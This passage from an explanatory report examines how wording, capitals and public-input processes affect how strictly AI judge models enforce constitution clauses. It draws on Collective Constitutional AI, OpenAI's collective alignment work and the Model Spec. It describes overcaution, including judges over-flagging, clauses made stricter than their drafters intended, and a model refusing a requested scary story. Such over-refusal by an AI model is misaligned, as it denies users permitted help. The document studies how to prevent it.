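The apparent conflict between Dillitzer and colleagues' results and the developers' guides mostly disappears once letter case is separated from what an instruction asks for. The reasoning models in the study barely responded to capitals, while developers warn that newer models, many of which reason before they answer, overreact to emphatic prompts. Attention to capitals appears in a model's internal weights as it reads, whereas developers deliberately train models to obey instructions such as "You MUST use this tool". A model could treat "must" and "MUST" identically and still call the tool every time, because both versions require it.

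The guides fit this distinction fairly well. OpenAI's explicit warning about capitals concerns GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. Its later examples are a demand for thoroughness in GPT-5 and absolute rules in GPT-5.5. The demand requires more work and the rules allow fewer exceptions, whatever their letter case. Claude Opus 4.6 can run with or without reasoning, since its thinking is off unless a developer turns it on, and Anthropic doesn't specify which setting its warning applies to.

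Anthropic's suggested rewrite, from "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when...", also removes an urgency marker, an obligation word and the all-caps lettering together. If overtriggering falls, any of the three could be responsible. The models in the letter-case study are small, with at most about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and none is a Claude model or one of the GPT models in the guides. The two bodies of evidence may differ only because they come from different models.

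A test on judges could separate capitals from urgency with four versions of the privacy clause:

| | No urgency marker | Urgency marker |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case | The assistant must never reveal... | Important: the assistant must never reveal... |
| Capitals | The assistant must NEVER reveal... | IMPORTANT: the assistant must NEVER reveal... |

With L as the same log-odds measure as before, the effect of capitals is

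½ · [L(capitals) − L(lower case)] + ½ · [L(capitals with marker) − L(lower case with marker)]

Repeating the comparison with the rows and columns swapped shows the effect of urgency. All four versions contain "must never", so any difference comes from emphasis and not from the strength of the rule.

The cases should include some that the clause doesn't cover, such as a request for the plumber's business number. The clause gives no reason to prefer either response there, so the researcher would instead measure how often the judge picks the refusal. If capitals make the judge pick the refusal more often in these cases, the judge is over-flagging. If capitals change its choices only on requests for the neighbour's private number, they are strengthening the clause where it applies.

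Running the same judge with reasoning on and off would test whether reasoning weakens the effect of capitals. Another condition could put the privacy clause in a list of sixteen, with capitals in that clause alone or in all sixteen, to test whether emphasis stops working when every clause has it. The researcher would need to repeat the test whenever the judge changes, since emphasis that corrects one version may make the next enforce the clause too strictly.

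## Turning lay drafters' language into calibrated clauses

Members of the public who help to shape a constitution rarely write its clauses. They write or vote on statements in everyday English, which researchers convert into clauses for the feedback model. A clause is calibrated if the model enforces it about as strictly, and in about the same cases, as its drafters intended. Conversion can easily make a clause less calibrated. In the best-documented public exercise, the researchers removed every "never", changed a "perhaps" to "most", and added capitals that weren't in the public's statements.

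### From public statement to comparison clause

Anthropic ran that exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part, a sample representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part, because pilot runs without this condition had attracted spam.

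The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement on its "group-aware consensus":

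GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

The team kept statements that scored above 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. They chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Three researchers merged overlapping statements, and the team reworded the results to fit the template "Choose the response that...". Anthropic explains that it had collected statements in the form "The AI should not do X" because this felt more natural for the public.

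The table follows six ideas through the process. Huang and colleagues pair only the first statement with its clause, and the other statements match their clauses by subject.

| Public statement | After merging | Clause, following "Choose the response that" |
|---|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | Unchanged | "is most respectful" |
| "The AI must be fair and impartial" | Unchanged, absorbing "The AI should be fair" | "is most fair and impartial" |
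| "AI should never control humans" | "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so" | "is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
| "The AI should never override the law" | "The AI should be law abiding" | "is as law abiding as possible" |
| "The AI should never provide misinformation" | Unchanged | "is least intended to provide misinformation" |
| The AI should "present a warning perhaps to always do outside research" | The AI should encourage the user to look to other sources | "most encourages the user to look to other sources" |

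None of the 75 finished clauses contains "must", "should", "always" or "never". Much of this wording was lost before the template was applied. In the published table of merged statements, twelve drew on at least one original with "always" or "never", and only four kept the word. In one case, merging made the wording stronger, since two of the three statements behind "never control, rule or lead" had said only "should not". Huang and colleagues tried to change as little as possible and settled disagreements by consensus, but they don't describe a rule for handling differences in how strongly statements were worded.

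The template also strengthens hedged statements. A judge that applies "most encourages" literally should prefer a response with three warnings to one with a single warning, even if the person who suggested the clause only said that the assistant could "perhaps" warn users to check elsewhere. The clause about misinformation changed from covering what the assistant provides to covering what it intends, so an honest mistake may no longer count.

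Two clauses in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), on self-harm and unlawful acts, contain "Do NOT choose responses that...", although the merged statements behind them have no capitals. The researchers probably copied the style of Anthropic's own constitution, which is printed in the same document and has a clause with the same phrase. If the capitals made a feedback model unusually strict about these two subjects, that strictness would come from Anthropic's wording rather than the public's.

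A comparison clause can go further than its drafters probably wanted. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one and the other refused. They link the refusal to the public clause "Choose the response that is least scary". This is weak evidence, because it is a single answer to a prompt that they may have designed to bring out differences. Still, the clause has no exception for users who want to be scared, and a person who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary may not have had horror stories in mind.

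### Public input without public wording

In pilot studies, OpenAI had about 1,000 people comment on its models' behaviour and on proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which over 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses instead of writing rules. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. They also scored ready-made criteria and wrote some of their own.

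A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers used these disagreements to propose changes to the Spec.

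Rankings contain no obligation words to interpret, such as a layperson's "never", so somebody has to infer the whole rule, including its scope and strength, from people's choices in particular cases. A participant who ranks a refusal first hasn't shown whether she would prefer refusal in every similar case or only in this one.

The 80% figure also depends on how one model interprets the Spec's hedges. OpenAI cites the rule that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" as an example, and acknowledges that different readings of it would lead to different rankings. A judge that read "generally" more strictly could find more or less disagreement with the public, even if the Spec and people's views stayed the same.

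### What a lay "never" or "maybe" expresses

When participants write the wording themselves, the researchers have to work out why they chose a strong or weak word. A short follow-up question can distinguish most of the possible reasons.

| What the word might express | Follow-up question for the drafter |
|---|---|
| Gravity | Would you accept a much less useful answer to keep to this rule? |
| Scope | Can you think of a case where breaking the rule would be right? |
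| Feeling | Did something happen that made you write this? |
| Doubt | Are you unsure about the rule itself, or about some of the cases? |
| Habit of speech | Would you object if the rule said "should not" instead? |

The answers can overlap, since someone may feel strongly about a rule because breaking it is dangerous. Polis collected none of this information. The researchers also influenced participants' wording by seeding Polis with 21 statements that began "The AI should" or "The AI shouldn't", and they edited some submissions to match. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users". The "should" in these statements therefore shows little about how binding their writers wanted them to be. One "never" in the table of merged statements comes from the researchers' own seed statement about giving information only when "very confident about its validity",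 and they dropped that "never" when they merged the statements.

A participant may also have had no settled intention behind the wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer questions about values without holding an opinion (a "non-attitude" in survey research), or construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They extend this argument to the principles in constitutions. If they are right, a participant who typed "never" might have typed "should avoid" on another day.

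Their evidence comes from ratings of prompts and responses, not from rules. In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are.

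Ghafouri and colleagues studied framing with a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

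Three pairs are a small sample, and a rater could reasonably see some difference between those two requests. Nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice, so the 16.7% also includes any inconsistency people would have shown without a change in wording. None of the tests compared "must" with "should". The study is a reason for researchers to ask drafters about a clause more than once, in different words, but it applies to clause strength only by analogy.

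Leaving out people who seem unsure would make the public look stricter, because in the harm ratings, less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than more consistent ones.

### How many agree, and how much it matters

People on Polis vote on a whole sentence, including words like "never". A participant who wants the assistant to protect phone numbers but can think of exceptions may vote against "must never reveal" and for "should not reveal". If the milder version won 90% agreement in both groups and the absolute version 80%, their consensus scores would be 0.81 and 0.64, and only the milder one would pass the 0.723 cut-off. The absolute version would fail because of a word that the researchers would have deleted anyway when they turned both versions into the same comparison clause.

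An easy way to test whether "never" lowers or raises agreement is to show each version of a statement to a random half of the participants. An exercise the size of Collective Constitutional AI could detect only large effects on a single statement. If its votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, each would have had about 139, or about 70 per version. With agreement around 85%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 390 votes per version, though a test that pooled many statements could measure the average effect with fewer votes on each.

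A high vote share doesn't mean that a clause should be strict. Almost everyone may want a friendly assistant but care little about an occasional curt answer, while a smaller majority may consider a rule about home addresses vital. Huang and colleagues gave every principle the same weight, though they acknowledge that some probably matter more to people than others. They mention that they could have used the consensus scores as weights during training. The highest score was 0.96, so the most popular clause would have counted about a third more than the least popular one that passed. Those weights would have reflected popularity and barely distinguished vital rules from trivial ones.

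Counting duplicates would not solve this either. Under one-clause sampling, an idea that appears in three clauses gets three times as many draws. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates to avoid this, because participants often submitted an idea without having seen that someone else already had.

Agreement with a hedged statement is particularly hard to interpret. "The assistant should generally avoid revealing phone numbers" can win votes both from people who want a near-ban and from people who want plenty of exceptions. A high cut-off may therefore favour vague statements. By contrast, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company's rules should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

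A separate question should therefore measure how strong participants want a rule to be. After voting on the rule, they could see a case where it conflicts with helpfulness and choose the response they prefer. Their choices would show how much helpfulness they are willing to give up for the rule.

### Five ways to carry strength into a clause

The simplest option is to keep the drafter's words and put the whole statement into the comparison prompt. Participants can then recognise their own sentence in the constitution, and researchers make fewer decisions on their behalf. This works well when the rule is simple and most judges apply it the same way. The main objection is that the meaning of the words then depends on the feedback model. In the experiments with a purchasing assistant, GPT-OSS treated "recommends" as binding and Grok mostly ignored it. A sentence that participants had agreed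 to could therefore be a rule for one judge and a suggestion for another.

Researchers can instead write every clause in neutral language and record its strength separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al.) does this with categories such as "Essential" and "Optional" that stand for numerical weights. A number is easy to publish and adjust, and it doesn't depend on how a judge interprets "must".

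In a system that draws one clause per comparison, sampling frequency can do the same job. For the note to the building manager, the privacy and helpfulness clauses gave Response A probabilities of 0.82 and 0.12, which averaged 0.47. If the privacy clause gets twice as many draws, the average becomes

(2 × 0.82 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.59

Sampling also works with hard labels, where the share that favours A rises from a half to two-thirds.

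But a weight can't express everything a drafter may mean by "never". Even if the privacy clause got nine draws in ten, a tenth of the labels would still favour the response that reveals more. A weight doesn't record exceptions either, and somebody still has to decide that one drafter's "never" gets a weight of 2 and another's gets 5.

A defined scale of obligation words, like the one Bradner wrote for internet standards, makes those decisions visible, because anyone can look up what each word means. A constitution could state that a response that breaks a MUST NOT clause loses to any response that doesn't, however helpful the first one is. Breaking a SHOULD NOT clause would count against a response, but other clauses could outweigh it, and a PREFER NOT clause would only break ties. However, turning every lay drafter's "must" into MUST would give an everyday word a technical meaning its author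 never chose. The judge may also fail to distinguish the levels, since the five verbs produced few distinct levels of compliance in some purchasing models.

Reasons, exceptions and examples settle disputed cases most directly. OpenAI illustrates many of its rules with a compliant response and a violation, often for a prompt close to the boundary. For example, when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant response provides the plan, while the violation first demands an ethical justification. OpenAI wants two readers to usually agree on whether an answer follows the rule.

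The objection is that this material adds content the public never voted on, and an exception can change a rule more than the choice of verb does. But the Polis format also left little room for exceptions, because a participant who votes on a single short sentence can't easily approve a rule and its exceptions together. Anthropic's own constitution has three clauses with an exception in brackets, such as one that discourages medical advice but allows general questions about medicine. None of the 75 public clauses has one.

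The remaining option is to try several wordings on the chosen feedback model, using paired tests like those described earlier, and pick the one that produces the intended verdicts. This accounts for how that model actually behaves, including any tendency to underreact to "should" or overreact to capitals. OpenAI tried something similar in its collective alignment work. A reasoning model analyzed disagreements between the public's rankings and the ranker's, proposed changes to the Spec, and tested them on the ranker to find those that improved agreement.

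The main weakness of choosing words by measurement is that the results can change with the model that does the ranking, as OpenAI notes of this automated process. The best wording for one judge may therefore be wrong for its successor. It may also mislead human readers, for instance if drafters mean an outright ban but "should avoid" is the wording that makes a particular judge enforce one. With enough candidate wordings, one will also match the test cases by luck.

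Drafters can combine these approaches. They can use exceptions and examples to define a clause's scope, use a weight or a rule about conflicts to show how serious it is, and measure whether the result works.

### Where published rules are absolute

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) separates how forceful a rule sounds from how much authority it has. Each section carries one of five levels:

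| Level | Who or what can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation, including OpenAI's own system messages |
| System | OpenAI, through system messages |
| Developer | Developers who build on the model, and the levels above |
| User | An explicit instruction from a user, and the levels above |
| Guideline | Context alone, without an explicit instruction |

OpenAI reserves the Root level for rules it considers necessary for all users and developers, most of which are prohibitions. It tries to place as many instructions as possible at the Guideline level. If two Root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

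The Spec does use absolute language for its most serious subjects. One of its "red-line principles" is that OpenAI's models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as terrorism or the creation of biological weapons. But this sentence is in an overview written mainly for human readers, where OpenAI makes commitments to the public. In the instructions to the model, a section's authority comes from the level assigned to it. One section at Root, the highest level, begins "The assistant must strive to follow all applicable instructions", where "strive to" hedges the requirement. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenage users and false premises.

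The levels also set who may switch a rule off, which weight, scope and threshold don't cover. A participant who writes "the assistant must never swear" may be happy for it to swear when someone asks for a realistic pirate. OpenAI uses this request as an example of context overriding a guideline. If so, her "never" belongs at the lowest level, but a judge couldn't infer that from her sentence alone.

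In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic believes the public will find the constitution inaccessible, it should have produced a version that suits them better. Inaccessibility is also a practical problem for a constitution with public input, because people who can't follow the final text can't check what happened to their statements.

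### Who has agreed to the rewritten clause?

When researchers rewrite sentences from a public exercise as clauses for a feedback model, they can change what participants agreed to. Keeping the original wording isn't neutral either, even though it looks more respectful, because the model then enforces its own interpretation, which participants didn't agree to.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their choices about merging and rewording could affect how well the clauses represent the public. OpenAI likewise didn't check its final proposals with participants, and says that finding out what they really wanted would require asking them again about each change and its effects on the model. It also warns that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate, because people find those parts harder to interpret. OpenAI is less likely to adopt public proposals for rules higher in the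 hierarchy of authority, which are harder to override.

One option is to ask lay drafters to approve the feedback model's verdicts as well as the rewritten clause. They would see a few concrete cases, each with two responses and the one the model chose under that clause. They don't need to know how the model interprets "generally" to judge whether it was right to withhold a neighbour's phone number.

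This would not need a much larger exercise. Six cases for each of 75 clauses would give 450 verdicts to check. If 1,002 people each reviewed 34 of them, the average number of votes per person on Polis, every verdict would get about 76 reviews. For a verdict with 80% approval, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

Approval can be misleading because whoever picks the cases can make almost any clause look reasonable by leaving out the awkward ones. Participants should therefore be able to add cases too. They may also accept a verdict because the model has already given it. Asking them to choose a response before they see the model's choice would reduce this, and an "unsure" option would let people without an opinion say so. Where the public is divided, the result should record the division. But the developer shouldn't aim for a judge that is 70% confident just because 70%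 of reviewers would withhold an address, unless the developer has decided that labels should reflect disagreement.

### Three statements, from original to clause

The first two statements below come from Collective Constitutional AI, and the third is made up. The drafters' answers to follow-up questions are assumed in all three.

The absolute statement is "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately." Researchers merged it with two similar statements, and the clause that resulted favours the response that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI". Under that clause, a soup recipe that mentions its origin twice could beat a better recipe that mentions it once. Suppose the drafter explains that she once spent ten minutes talking to a customer-service bot that she took for a person. By "always", she meant every conversation, not every message, and she sees nothing wrong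 with a role-play that the user has started. A calibrated clause could read:

> In the first reply of a conversation, or when the user sincerely asks, choose the response that makes clear it comes from an AI. One clear statement is enough. In other replies, choose the more helpful response, but never choose one that seriously claims to be human over one that doesn't.

"Never" stays in the only part of the rule for which she allowed no exceptions. "Immediately" stays too, as the first reply.

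In the hedged statement, the drafter suggests that the assistant should "perhaps" warn people to do their own research. If asked what she was unsure about, she might say that warnings are useful for medical or financial questions but irritating when someone wants to know the capital of Peru. She would then be unsure about which cases the rule covers. She would also prefer a useful answer without a warning to a poor answer with one.

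> If a mistake could affect someone's health, money or legal position, and the two responses are about equally useful, choose the one that suggests checking another source. One suggestion is enough. Otherwise, choose the more useful response.

The last sentence is there for one-clause sampling, because a judge given only this clause would otherwise have no instruction for cases where one response is much better than the other.

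The angry statement is "NEVER EVER tell anyone where someone lives!! People get killed because of this." The capitals and exclamation marks convey feeling, but the second sentence gives a reason, and that reason supports a strict rule. It also helps with scope, since nobody is in danger because a clinic tells a patient which address it has for her. The drafter confirms that she would accept a much less helpful answer to prevent a disclosure. A first attempt might be:

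> Choose the response that doesn't help the user find out where another private individual lives, however helpful the other response is. If both help, choose the one that helps less. For the user's own address or a business's address, choose the more helpful response. The aim is to protect people from stalking and violence.

The words "if both help" keep the clause effective when both responses break it. The researchers then compare this clause with the drafter's original words and a plain comparison, "Choose the response that reveals least about where people live." The table gives invented probabilities that a judge picks the response withholding the address.

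| Request | Verdict drafters approved | Original words (%) | Plain comparison (%) | First attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks where a named woman lives | Withhold | 97 | 93 | 96 |
| A stranger asks how to trace her through public records | Withhold | 58 | 71 | 90 |
| A patient asks which address her clinic has for her | Give | 64 | 77 | 8 |
| A user asks for the address of a bakery | Give | 22 | 61 | 5 |
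| A fan asks which house a footballer lives in | Withhold | 88 | 84 | 46 |

With the original words, the judge chooses wrongly only in the patient case, but with the plain comparison it also gets the bakery case wrong. The first attempt gets both right but would allow the footballer's address to be given out, because he isn't a private individual. The researchers had replaced the drafter's "someone" with "private individual", which removed protection from people she had meant to include.

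Changing the phrase to "another person" should correct this. The researchers would then need to test the new version on requests they hadn't used to choose the wording, such as one for a judge's home address or a question from a paramedic trying to reach a patient. The paramedic's request could expose another gap, because the clause includes "however helpful" and has no exception for emergencies, so the drafters would have to decide whether they want one.
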